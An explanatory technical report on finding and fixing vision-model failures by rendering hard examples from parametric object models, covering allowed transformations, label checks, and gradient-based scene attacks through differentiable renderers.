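# Generating hard training examples from parametric object models to find and fix vision model failures

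## What are parametric object models and hard examples?

A parametric object model describes an object or a scene with a list of adjustable numbers, such as the position of the camera, the brightness of a lamp or the length of a car. A program called a renderer turns the list into a picture. Computer vision researchers use renderers to find where image-recognition software fails, and sometimes to fix those failures.

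The vision models in this report are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights fitted to examples. A vision model takes in an image and outputs an answer, such as the name of an object (classification) or a box around every car in view (detection). It can do well on a collection of test photographs and still fail on a bus seen from a slightly odd angle. A developer who has only photographs must wait for such a failure to turn up, but one with a parametric model of the bus can turn it a degree at a time, find the angles at which the network fails, and add images from those angles to the next round of training.

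### From scene parameters to a prediction

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) represents the process as F(R(θ)). The renderer R turns scene parameters θ into an image R(θ), and the vision model F maps that image to an answer.

Suppose the object is a digital bus on a plain background, with the scene laid out as in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021). Ten numbers describe the camera: one for the field of view, three for its position, three for the point it aims at and three for which way is up. Eleven numbers describe each lamp's size, position, aim and colour. θ is therefore a list of 21 numbers with one lamp and 54 with four.

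The bus is a mesh, a surface made of small flat triangles. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) describes how a renderer projects the triangles onto the flat image, finds the triangle nearest the camera at each pixel, and computes a colour from the material, the tilt of the surface and the light. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, the renderer turns the 21 numbers into 150,528 colour values. The classifier uses these values to compute a score for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest score.

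An annotator has to label a photograph after it is taken, but the label of a rendered image is known in advance because whoever ran the renderer chose the object, such as a bus. That person also has the exact position, colour and material of everything in the image. Each new image needs no manual labelling, but someone has to build the bus model first, and the label is correct only if the image still shows a bus.

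A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel changes when a scene parameter changes slightly. These rates of change, called gradients, indicate which way a search should adjust the parameters. Kato and colleagues note that gradients can be approximate, provided they are accurate enough to be useful.

### Kinds of object model

The simplest version uses points instead of objects. In one set of experiments, Madan and colleagues drew these points from two known distributions. Every coordinate was between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other, so the correct label of any point was unambiguous.

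*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) builds scenes from cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours, with three to ten objects in each picture. For everyday objects, researchers often use meshes from computer-aided design. *ShapeNet* (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015) sorted 220,000 of them into 3,135 categories.

A single mesh has a fixed shape, so the search can vary only how it is posed, lit and viewed. Morphable face models make the shape adjustable too. They match each point on one example face to the same point on all the others, so a weighted mixture of the faces is itself a plausible face. *3D Morphable Face Models* (Egger, Smith et al., 2019) traces the approach to 1999. Learned shape codes also make the shape adjustable, but without this matching. *DeepSDF* (Park, Florence et al., 2019) describes a network that takes a shape code and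 a point in space and returns the distance from that point to the shape's surface. Gradually changing one code into another therefore morphs one shape into the other.

The richest models start from photographs of a real scene. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) fits a network that gives the density and colour at any point from any viewing direction, so it can render views that no camera took. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) replaces the network with a cloud of soft blobs, called splats, each with its own position, spread, opacity and colour. Splats fit the same chain. *PG-3DGS* (2026) writes their renderer as R(θ; π), where θ describes the splats and π the camera, and every step is differentiable in the splats' parameters. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) describes a method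 that needs no photographs. It generates splat objects from a written description and uses them to attack image models.

Realistic object models made of splats are harder to control. They have a long list of parameters, and no single one sets the length of a bus. Reconstructed scenes also look right near the photographed viewpoints but can turn foggy away from them. *ArtisanGS* (2026) warns that this can affect the results of models trained on real images. If a classifier fails on such a view, the fog may be the cause.

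### Failures, hard examples and attack rate

A classifier fails at θ when F(R(θ)) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. A detector fails when it misses an object or puts the box in the wrong place. For example, in one scene that Jain and colleagues altered, the detector missed a grey car in the immediate foreground.

Any classifier fails if the camera points at the floor instead of the object, so researchers restrict the scene parameters to an allowed set, a range within which they assume the correct label stays the same. For example, the allowed set might permit thirty degrees of rotation and a lamp between two levels of brightness. A hard example is an image from the allowed set that the tested model misclassifies or classifies correctly by only a small margin.

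Other names are in use. Jain and colleagues speak of a semantic counterexample, which they find by looking for the smallest change π to the scene parameters such that

F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ)).

This definition compares the model's new answer with its earlier answer rather than with the true label. The two definitions agree if the model was right about the starting image and the true label has not changed. Some papers use the term "semantic adversarial example", while Madan and colleagues prefer "in-distribution adversarial example" because they search only within the range from which they drew the training images.

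The attack rate is the share of starting images, all handled correctly by the model, for which a search finds a failure. Madan and colleagues measured it in 2021 on ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier that they had trained on about half a million renders of ShapeNet objects. They found failures for 71% of starting images when they searched over the camera parameters and 42% when they searched over the lighting. The camera failures were, on average, 1.83% of the parameters' range away from the starting values.

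The denominator excludes images that the network misclassified before the search. ResNet-18 was right on about 75% of fresh renders of the objects in its training set, so if the same rates hold throughout, only about a fifth of all renders were both correctly classified and free of any camera failure the search could find. An attack rate is also a lower bound on the share of images with such a failure, because a stronger search might find more.

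### Why test accuracy can miss them

Test accuracy is an average over random draws, so it can be high even when failures exist. If failures make up one part in 10,000 of the allowed set, a test on 1,000 random renders has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. A camera on a moving car captures far more than 1,000 images, so it may still encounter failures that the test missed.

The clearest demonstration uses the abstract points. Madan and colleagues trained small networks that scored above 99% on fresh test points, yet their search found a misclassified point near every correctly classified one. More training data eventually helped, but the amount needed grew almost a hundredfold when the number of coordinates rose from 20 to 100, and with 500 coordinates ten million points were not enough. They attribute this to random training points almost never landing close to the true boundary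 between classes when there are many coordinates. The network's boundary therefore ends up slightly misplaced, and a search can find the misclassified points that lie between it and the true one.

It is less certain that the same explanation covers pictures of objects. The classifiers in the rendered experiments scored between 58% and 82% on objects from their training set, so their failures were common and evident without a search. The search showed how close the failures were to the successes.

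An average can also hide a bad combination of conditions. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used 3DB, a toolkit for testing vision models in simulation, to render an orange against many backgrounds and at many sizes. A ResNet-18 classifier trained on photographs was generally very accurate at twofold zoom, but the same zoom made it fail in one well-lit mountain setting. Neither the average over backgrounds nor the average over zoom levels would have revealed this failure.

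### Pixel-space attacks

Much of the method comes from earlier work that has no object model. A pixel-space attack starts from a finished image x and adds a small change δ, chosen independently for each pixel value, so as to make the model err. The usual limit is the L-infinity bound, under which no single value may change by more than ε, however many of them change at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

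x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The method changes each value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. Each change can be too small to see, but the effects of many changes add up. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the bound after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses it as the standard attack. Jain and colleagues turn either method into a search over scenes by replacing x + δ with θ + π and computing the gradient through the renderer.

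### Three ways to train on generated images

Augmentation means adding generated images to the training data, however they were chosen. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for new examples that are hard for the current model and trains the model on them. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to mining for hard examples among all the permitted changes. They also note that ordinary augmentation uses changes that are likely to occur in the test data, such as shifting the picture sideways, whereas pixel attacks produce inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally. A hard example from an object model is also found by search, but it shows something that could really occur, such as a bus standing at a certain angle.

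Domain randomisation renders images with random scene parameters and trains on all of them, without searching for hard ones, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained a detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises the reasoning that if the label does not depend on texture or lighting, varying them at random encourages the network to ignore them.

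In symbols, let w stand for the network's weights and A(θ) for the allowed set around a starting scene θ. Domain randomisation looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over random scenes:

min over w of E[ L(F_w(R(θ)), y) ].

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

min over w of E[ max over θ′ in A(θ) of L(F_w(R(θ′)), y) ].

The second line is Mądry and colleagues' formula with scene parameters in place of pixel changes. In practice, no search is sure to reach the true maximum, so training uses the worst scene the search found.

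### The full cycle

A complete experiment goes through six steps.

1. Choose the object model, and check that the vision model recognises it in an easy pose. Leclerc and colleagues did this for 16 kinds of object on a white background. Their classifier got the lemon right every time but the bowl in only 17.5% of renders, against 84% for real photographs of bowls. One learns little from a failure on a tilted bowl if the upright one fails too.
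2. Restrict the transformations to an allowed set. Johnson and colleagues required that no two objects intersect and that each be at least partly visible.
3. Search the allowed set for scenes with a high loss, using gradients if the renderer supplies them and repeated trial and selection if it does not.
4. Check that the label still holds and that the picture is sound. When Madan and colleagues extended their search to real photographs, the program that produced the new viewpoints sometimes returned a blur, and they left those images out.
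5. Add the surviving images, with their labels, to the training data and retrain.
6. Search again, this time on the retrained model.

The last step matters because retraining changes the weights, and a network that now handles the old hard examples may have new ones close by. In their experiment with 100-coordinate points, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 failures to 100,000 training points, retrained and searched again. The attack rate was still 1.0. They had expected this because the failures came from the same range as the rest of the data, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger. This was an artificial problem, but Jain and colleagues report better robustness after adding hard examples of rendered objects.

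## Which transformations are allowed, and does the label still hold?

An image found by the search that the network gets wrong is a network failure only if it still shows the labelled object. The limits on allowed transformations are supposed to guarantee this, but no formula exists for setting them. Researchers mostly set them by eye and then check some of the resulting images.

Jain and colleagues state what they want from a model as a semantic robustness condition. A model F is robust around a scene θ if, for every other scene θ′,

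θ′ ≈ θ implies F(R(θ′)) ≈ F(R(θ)).

On the left, ≈ means that θ′ lies within a distance ε of θ. A norm measures that distance by turning a list of changes into one number. The L-infinity norm takes the largest absolute change, the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance. On the right, ≈ means that the outputs are as close as the application requires. For example, a classifier might have to return the same label, and a detector nearly the same boxes.

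The condition leaves out the true label, as does their definition of a counterexample. Whether that label stays the same within ε depends on the task. A car detector should draw the same box when the car changes colour, but a colour classifier should change its answer.

### Choosing a range for each parameter

Rigid pose is the easiest transformation to restrict. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it with six numbers: three angles of rotation, two shifts across the image and a scale. Each number has a minimum and a maximum, chosen so that people can still recognise the object. Moving the camera around an object gives the same view of it as turning the object, but moving the camera also changes the background, while turning the object changes the direction of the light on it. The camera's distance and aim also need limits that keep the object in the frame. Some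 limits depend on the scene. For example, Jain and colleagues require a shifted car to stay on the road.

Lighting may need only a few adjustable numbers, while shape can need thousands. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used five lighting numbers for a single object: the strength of the surrounding light, the strength of one lamp and the lamp's position. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) changed shape by moving the corner points of a mesh. Each mesh was divided finely enough to have more than 10,000 points, and each point has three coordinates, which gives over 30,000 adjustable numbers. In one comparison, each point could move by at most 0.002 along each axis. This allows small dents and ripples but is too little to lengthen a bus. A morphable model can change such overall proportions but can't produce stray dents.

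Changing an object's colour or material is harmless in some tasks but can change the correct answer in others. Zeng and colleagues attacked a network that answers questions about CLEVR scenes. Many of the questions ask it to find or count objects of a given colour, and the attack often succeeded by changing the colour of the object the question was about. Turning a grey cube blue would have changed the correct count of grey objects, but Zeng and colleagues inspected the images and concluded that their penalty on visible change had kept the original answers correct. Questions about whether an object was metal or rubber were no easier to attack than others, because the penalty left little room to alter the material.

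If the allowed set of transformations is too narrow, the model looks better than it is. Jain and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, an object detector, on synthetic street scenes. Its mean average precision (a score out of 100 for how well it finds and labels objects) was 99.4. The score stayed between 98.2 and 99.7 when they changed only one of colour, weather, foliage, position, rotation or mesh, but fell to 65.9 when they changed position, rotation and mesh together.

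A wider range of transformations contains more failures, but some of them may be useless. In the same study, the VGG-16 classifier was right on 98.6% of unaltered renders. Jain and colleagues then tried five random rotations of each object and kept one that the classifier got wrong, if there was one. Accuracy fell to 83.0% when the rotations stayed within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) in either direction, and to 58.2% within 0.75 radians (43 degrees). An attack rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of rotations allowed. If that range includes views in which nobody could identify the object, the search will tend to select them, and training on them may teach the network to guess.

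### Keeping the search inside

The most direct way to restrict a search is a hard bound. After each step, the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value. Ruan and colleagues instead build the bound into the parameters:

θ = A · tanh(z) + B.

B is the middle of the range and A is half its width. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, θ stays within bounds for any z the search uses.

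A hard bound is easy to state and check, but its position is partly arbitrary. Jain and colleagues chose their settings after three people had separately inspected the images. One of their attacks had a pose bound of 1.0 for the classifier VGG-16 and 3.0 for another, ResNet-50. If these are in radians, as their random ranges are, the first allows 57 degrees and the second 172. The results for the two networks therefore cover different sets of allowed changes. Another of their attacks had no explicit bound. It took five steps of 0.15 in each pose parameter for VGG-16, so it could move each one by at most 0.75, but its steps for ResNet-50 were three times as large. Separate bounds also allow a scene's angle, light and shape to reach their limits together, which may make it unrecognisable even if each change is mild by itself.

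A penalty on distance replaces the cut-off with a trade-off. Jain and colleagues adapted an attack that minimises

‖π‖ + c · f(θ + π),

where π is the change to the scene, f falls as the model gets closer to an error, and c sets how much an error is worth. The search prefers nearby failures, which are more likely to keep their label. But nothing stops it from going far if only a distant scene fools the model, and the result depends on c, which they set to 0.1. It also depends on the norm. The L1 norm favours a large change to a few parameters, while the L2 norm tends to spread the change over many.

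The third option is to choose parameters that leave implausible scenes out altogether. Liu and colleagues did this for lighting. They treat the light reaching an object as a function u(ω), which gives the brightness arriving from each direction ω, and write it as a weighted sum of fixed patterns on a sphere, called spherical harmonics:

u(ω) ≈ Σ U(l,m) · Y(l,m)(ω), for l from 0 to 6 and m from −l to l.

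The patterns Y add up to form the lighting as sine waves add up to form a sound, and those with a higher l vary faster across the sphere. There are 2l + 1 patterns for each l, so stopping at l = 6 leaves 49, and with three colour channels the search has 49 × 3 = 147 coefficients U to adjust. The search cannot produce high-frequency lighting, such as a fine checkerboard of bright and dark directions, because that requires patterns with l above 6.

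Allowing only slowly varying light loses little if the object is matte, because a matte surface averages the light from a whole hemisphere. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first few lighting patterns reproduced a matte surface's brightness to within about 1%. Their renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant light and no shadows. This allowed set leaves out sharp reflections on polished car paint and hard shadows across a street, both of which are common outdoors. It still includes some odd scenes, since slowly varying light can be bright green and come from below.

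For outdoor scenes, Liu and colleagues restricted the lighting further by using a skylight model, which computes all the lighting coefficients from the cloudiness of the atmosphere (turbidity) and two angles for the sun's position. Every setting therefore corresponds to some kind of daylight. They still found lighting that fooled the classifier, though it was harder to find with so few parameters. The model doesn't include street lamps, headlights or tunnels, so a network that passes this test may still fail at night.

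### Degrees, metres and colour values

A single bound ε on the whole list θ is a problem because the parameters have different units. Suppose a search turns a bus by 10 degrees, moves it by half a metre and changes its red value by 20. Neither the sum nor the maximum of these numbers means much. Writing the angle in radians instead of degrees would make it count for far less, although the scene would be the same.

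One remedy is to set a separate bound for each kind of parameter. Liu and colleagues allowed changes of 0.1 for each lighting coefficient but only 0.002 for surface points. Another is to divide each change by the width of that parameter's range. Madan and colleagues did this when they reported how far away their failures were. Both remedies depend on someone choosing sensible ranges. Jain and colleagues add that a good norm should also approximate human perception, and that it is unclear whether one formula can do this for every parameter. For weather or background, it is not obvious what adding a small change means.

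Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring change in the rendered image. If Δyᵢ is the change in the three colour values of pixel i, and the image has N pixels, their measure is

p = √( (1/N) · Σ ‖Δyᵢ‖² ).

This is the typical colour change per pixel, whatever caused it, so it puts rotation, lighting and material on one scale and allows direct comparison with pixel-space attacks.

They limited the change to the image in two ways. With a differentiable renderer, they clipped any pixel change greater than 18 on the 0–255 colour scale. No setting of the scene parameters produces exactly the clipped image, but the effect was small in their tests on ResNet-34. Out of about 200,000 pixels, they clipped an average of 6.3 when they altered the surface directions, 1.6 for lighting and none for material. With a non-differentiable renderer, they added the squared image change to the loss as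 a penalty. This keeps the image consistent with the scene but doesn't guarantee that the change stays within the limit.

However, distance between images is a poor guide to distance between scenes. Sliding a striped bus sideways by the width of one stripe changes a large share of its pixels, even though the bus has barely moved. Because rendering is continuous, a small enough change in the scene makes only a small change in the image. Zeng and colleagues argue that continuity guarantees the reverse, that a small change in the image means a small change in the scene, but a plain white ball can turn through any angle without changing a single pixel.

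A scene can also remain plausible after a large change to its image. Liu and colleagues compared images in which the largest change to any pixel value was the same, about 0.82 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Their changes to lighting and shape left a natural-looking picture, while independent pixel changes of that size did not. The right measure of change depends on the purpose. Zeng and colleagues wanted changes that a viewer would not notice, whereas someone testing a self-driving car's camera wants scenes that could occur, whether or not they look different from the starting scene.

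### When the label changes

Occlusion can gradually remove the evidence for a label. As a lorry covers more of a bus, the correct label eventually becomes "lorry", although the bus is still in the list of scene parameters. To measure the occlusion, a renderer can draw the bus alone and then in the scene, and a program can compare the number of visible bus pixels. Requiring a minimum visible share removes the worst cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the bus is recognizable, because a visible fifth may be the front with its destination sign or a blank stretch of side panel.

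Some views are ambiguous even when nothing blocks the object. From directly behind, a bus, a lorry and a railway carriage can all look like rectangles with two lights. A broader label can help. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* uses WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, to replace narrow labels with more abstract ones whose boundaries are clearer. If the label is "vehicle", mistaking the bus for a lorry no longer counts as an error, but the test also misses cases where the model confuses the two in views that clearly show which is which.

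It is harder to tell whether the label still holds after a large deformation, because the search pushes the shape towards another class. Liu and colleagues altered the mesh of a jaguar so that a classifier labelled it "cat" from one side and "dog" from the other. If the changes are slight, the classifier is wrong. But a search allowed to make larger changes could give the animal a dog's muzzle and ears, which would make "dog" a reasonable label.

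For a detector, the label includes the position of the bounding box, so moving a car can make its old box wrong. Jain and colleagues chose steps small enough that they could reuse the original boxes.

### Checking the images

To check that the labels still held, Jain and colleagues showed 15 hard examples to each of 30 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants named the object, then rated the realism of the change from 1 to 10 with the unmodified image shown alongside. They named the object correctly 98% of the time. VGG-16, the network under attack, was right on 49% to 66% of its hard examples, depending on the attack, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of its errors. The median realism rating averaged 6.67 and the mean was 6.35.

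The survey covered at most 450 images, from a test set of 3,670 objects. If participants could see the original while naming the object, that made the task easier. Without a rating for unaltered renders, it is hard to tell whether 6.67 is a good score.

They also used two automatic measures. LPIPS compares two images by the features that a neural network extracts from them, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the feature statistics of two collections of images. Lower scores mean greater similarity on both. The two measures ranked the objects differently. By LPIPS, buses differed more from their starting images than any of the other eleven classes, but by FID they differed less than average.

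FID also didn't match people's judgments. It was about 0.1 for street scenes made with a different renderer, against 4 to 32 for the various classes of single objects, which should mean that the street scenes were far better. But participants gave them an average realism of only 4.74, which Jain and colleagues attribute to the renderer's poor quality. FID probably didn't reflect this because the starting images came from the same renderer and had the same defects. Both measures compare a hard example with its starting point, and neither tests whether it looks real or whether its label is correct.

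*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) treats keeping the label and looking unmodified as separate conditions for an altered image. An image keeps its label if the label people most often give it is the same as before. The paper excludes starting images with more than one valid label. It then tests whether images look unmodified after six published attacks that recolour photographs or edit them with an image generator. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). For all six attacks, altered images scored lower than real ones by more than the permitted 0.2. For the simplest attack, which shifts hue and saturation, the average ratings were 0.92 for real images and −1.06 for altered ones.

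The result covers edited photographs, not renders, and a picture can look doctored while its label is still correct. But the result shows how unreliable a researcher's own impression of realism can be. Fazlija and colleagues define the standard as the kind of image an attack starts from, so the same test would work for rendered buses, compared with other rendered buses.

Such a study costs about £215 per attack. GPT-4o, which accepts both images and text, could rate 2,966 images for about $4.90, but it consistently flagged the altered ones for only four of the six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as a first screen.

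According to *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), several other recent automatic checks reject a test image as invalid if images like it are rare in the training data. These checks agreed with human judges up to 78% of the time. Searches for hard examples often aim to find rare views, so such checks may discard the most useful images. The paper's own method, which combines many image measures with human labels for selected examples, did better than filters based on a single measure.

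Using another vision model to check labels is also risky. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* warns about this risk with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a description. CLIP can confirm a label only on images it handles well, so a test that relies on it will leave out the images that fool CLIP too. The paper instead proposes pairing each attack image with an ordinary one made from the same description, and taking into account whether the classifier gets the ordinary one right.

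Ruan and colleagues check the naturalness of images during the search. Their method reconstructs an object from a single photograph, and without this check the search often produced distorted shapes and physically impossible scenes. They trained a network to score naturalness using 120,000 images, which GPT-4o rated on a five-point scale before volunteers corrected the ratings. Adding this score to the search raised average visual realism from 1.60 to 2.52 and physical plausibility from 1.39 to 2.57. The attacked model's accuracy also rose, from 48.6% to 54.0%, so some of the earlier failures may have come from unrealistic images rather than difficult poses. The improved scores are still about half of the maximum, and they come from GPT-4o, which also supplied the training ratings.

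Ruan and colleagues also reproduced the poses by hand with 12 real household and traffic objects and filmed them, which gave 3,807 frames. The model had recognised every object in its natural position and none in the generated hard examples. On the filmed versions it was right 51.3% of the time. They attribute the difference to variation in the camera and to differences between generated and real images. Many of the poses were therefore hard for the model in reality too, but less hard than in the generated images.

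## How does gradient search through a renderer find failures?

An allowed set may contain millions of scenes, so a program has to choose which to render. A gradient search calculates whether turning the bus slightly left or right would lower the classifier's confidence in its answer, turns the bus that way, and repeats the process.

### From the loss to the scene

A change in a scene parameter alters the pixels, and the altered pixels change the loss. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the two effects. If Iᵢ is the i-th colour value in the image and θⱼ is one scene parameter, then

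∂L/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂Iᵢ) · (∂Iᵢ/∂θⱼ).

The first factor comes from the network and is the same gradient that a pixel-space attack uses. The second comes from the renderer. A scene parameter changes many colour values together, so the sum adds up their effects on the loss. If brightening a lamp raises the loss through some pixels and lowers it equally through others, the gradient for the lamp's brightness is zero.

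In matrix form this is ∇L(θ) = Jᵀ ∇L(I), where J has a row for every colour value in the image and a column for every scene parameter. For a 224 by 224 image, J has about 3.2 million entries with 21 parameters and about 4.5 billion with 30,000 mesh coordinates. Programs avoid storing J by working backwards from the loss, first through the network and then through the renderer, which gives the gradient for every parameter in one pass. *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport* (2026) applies this calculation to a renderer that follows light over several bounces, so the gradient also covers parameters that affect the object only indirectly, such as the colour of a wall that reflects light onto it.

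### An example with one parameter

Suppose a classifier has to recognise a flat matte patch under a lamp, and the only scene parameter is φ, the angle between the direction the patch faces and the direction of the lamp. The brightness of the patch is 0.8 cos φ. The classifier's score is 5 × brightness − 3, and a negative score is a failure. The chain rule gives

d(score)/dφ = 5 × (−0.8 sin φ) = −4 sin φ.

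At φ = 20° the score is 0.76 and the derivative is −1.37 per radian, or about −0.024 per degree. Increasing the angle therefore lowers the score. A search that uses only the sign of the gradient, with steps of 5°, goes through these values:

| φ | 20° | 25° | 30° | 35° | 40° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.06 | −0.17 |

The search reaches a failure after five steps. The score crosses zero at about 41°, but extending the first gradient in a straight line would have predicted a crossing near 52°. A gradient is accurate only close to where the program computed it, so the search computes a new one after every step.

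Now suppose the allowed set runs from 0° to 35°. The search stops at 35° with a score of 0.28. No failure exists in this range, because the score falls steadily all the way to 35° and is still positive there. With dozens of parameters, we usually can't prove that no failure exists.

The result also depends on where the search starts. At φ = 0° the derivative is zero, so the search never moves, even if the allowed set extends to 45°. In this example, a small random rotation before the first step would be enough to let the search move.

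### Changing the light and the surface

Liu and colleagues apply the chain rule to lighting and to the shape of a mesh. Their cost C rewards the search for lowering the network's confidence in the correct label. It can also include a second term that rewards higher confidence in a particular wrong label. The lighting update is

U ← U − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂U),

where U is the list of lighting coefficients (the weights of the spherical harmonics) and γ is the step size. For a matte surface, the colour of a pixel is

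I = ρ · Σ U(l,m) · g(l) · Y(l,m)(n),

where ρ is the surface's own colour, n is the direction it faces, and g(l) is a fixed number that measures how strongly matte surfaces respond to patterns of frequency l. The derivative with respect to one coefficient is therefore ρ · g(l) · Y(l,m)(n), which doesn't depend on the current lighting. Each coefficient adds a fixed pattern of shading to the picture, so the renderer's part of the gradient stays exact however large the step. Only the network's part needs a new calculation. Their formula also makes g(l) zero for l = 3 and l = 5, so 54 of the 147 coefficients have no effect on the image and the search never changes them.

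The update for the corner points V of the mesh has one more link:

V ← V − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂N) · (∂N/∂V).

N lists the directions the triangles face. Moving a corner tilts its triangles and changes how much light they receive, unless the corner stays within the triangle's plane. If the corner moves a small distance d out of the plane, the triangle tilts by d/h radians, where h is the triangle's height from the opposite edge to that corner. With h = 0.02, a movement of 0.002 tilts the triangle by about 6 degrees. The shading of a finely divided mesh can therefore change noticeably while its outline barely moves.

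Liu and colleagues tested both updates on ResNet-101, a classifier trained on photographs. Moving the surface points of a banana changed the network's top label from banana, at 99% confidence, to slug, at 91%. Changing the lighting on a T-shirt changed the top label from T-shirt, at 86%, to miniskirt, at 28%, with T-shirt second at 21%. A search usually took fewer than ten steps and a few seconds. They report that the earlier method of Zeng and colleagues took 12 minutes on average.

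To fool the network from several viewpoints with one light or one shape, the search adds up the gradients from all the cameras before each step. For the jaguar with two wrong labels, each camera has a different target label.

### Turning pixel attacks into scene attacks

Liu and colleagues wrote their updates for particular parameters. Jain and colleagues instead replace x + δ with R(θ + π), which works for any gradient-based pixel attack, and they apply it to three such attacks.

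The iterative fast gradient sign method becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α · sign(Jᵀ ∇s),

where s is the network's raw score for the correct label, ∇s is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would raise the correct score instead of lowering it.) Taking the sign means that every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by its full step, however little it affects the score. An angle and a corner point need very different steps, so for VGG-16 Jain and colleagues set α to 0.15 for pose and 0.002 for corner points.

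Gradient descent leaves out the sign, so parameters with a stronger effect move further:

θₖ₊₁ = Π(θₖ − α · Jᵀ ∇s).

Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the allowed set.

Unlike the other attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack penalises distance, by adding the size of the change to a weighted term f. For the attack to accept any wrong label, f must be the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score, or zero once another label scores higher. Jain and colleagues minimise the sum with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Their paper gives the norm used to measure the change as L1 in one place and L2 in another, so it is unclear whether the search favoured a few large changes or many small ones.

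They ran five steps of each attack on VGG-16, which had been right on 98.6% of the unaltered renders. Its accuracy on the altered ones depended mostly on whether the search could change the pose:

| Attack | Corner points only | Pose only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient sign | 86.2% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Gradient descent | 89.7% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.2% | 54.3% | 48.5% |

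Accuracy fell most on buses, of which VGG-16 recognised 96.9% before the attacks and none after any of the three. The ranking of the attacks means little, because Carlini-Wagner was the weakest on ResNet-50, where the step sizes were different. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the settings.

Changing the lighting had no effect on accuracy in Jain and colleagues' experiments, although it was enough to fool the network that Liu and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that the labels differed. Jain and colleagues' classifier had to tell apart twelve kinds of object, such as buses, helmets and boats, while Liu and colleagues' labels included T-shirt and miniskirt, which are easy to confuse. The two groups also used different renderers and lighting settings.

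For street scenes, Jain and colleagues started from images instead of scene files. A system called 3D-SDN estimates the scene parameters from an image, the attack changes them, and 3D-SDN renders the result. This process leaves visible defects even if the scene is unchanged, and those defects might make a detector fail. They therefore put the unaltered images through the same process and retrained the detector on the results before attacking it.

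### Edges and visibility

A standard renderer assigns exactly one triangle to each pixel, which causes a problem for gradients, as Kato and colleagues explain. Suppose a pixel lies just inside the edge of a plain white bus on a black background. If the bus moves by a tiny amount, the pixel stays white, so the computed gradient is zero, but if the bus moves a little further, the pixel turns black. The same is true along the whole outline, so the gradient for the bus's position is zero even though moving the bus changes the picture.

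Some renderers leave the image unchanged and approximate the gradient. OpenDR, from 2014, estimates it from colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so only pixels near an edge contribute. Others, such as Soft Rasterizer, change the image by letting several triangles contribute to each pixel, with weights that depend on each triangle's distance from the pixel. This makes the gradient useful but blurs the edges.

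Redner, the renderer Jain and colleagues used for single objects, takes a third approach, which relies on each pixel's colour being an average over a small area of the image. If the white bus covers half of a pixel, the pixel's brightness is 0.5, and if the edge advances by a tenth of the pixel's width, the brightness becomes 0.6. The average changes smoothly as the edge moves, even though the colour jumps at the edge. Redner estimates the gradient in the smooth areas with ordinary random samples and takes extra samples along the edges to measure the jump.

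According to a 2020 survey by Kato and colleagues, this method requires that meshes don't intersect and that the scene has no point lights or perfect mirrors. Finding and sampling all the edges is slow, and the resulting gradients are noisy. A later method avoids the edge search, but at the time of the survey it still took between a few seconds and tens of seconds per image, which Kato and colleagues considered impractical for training a network.

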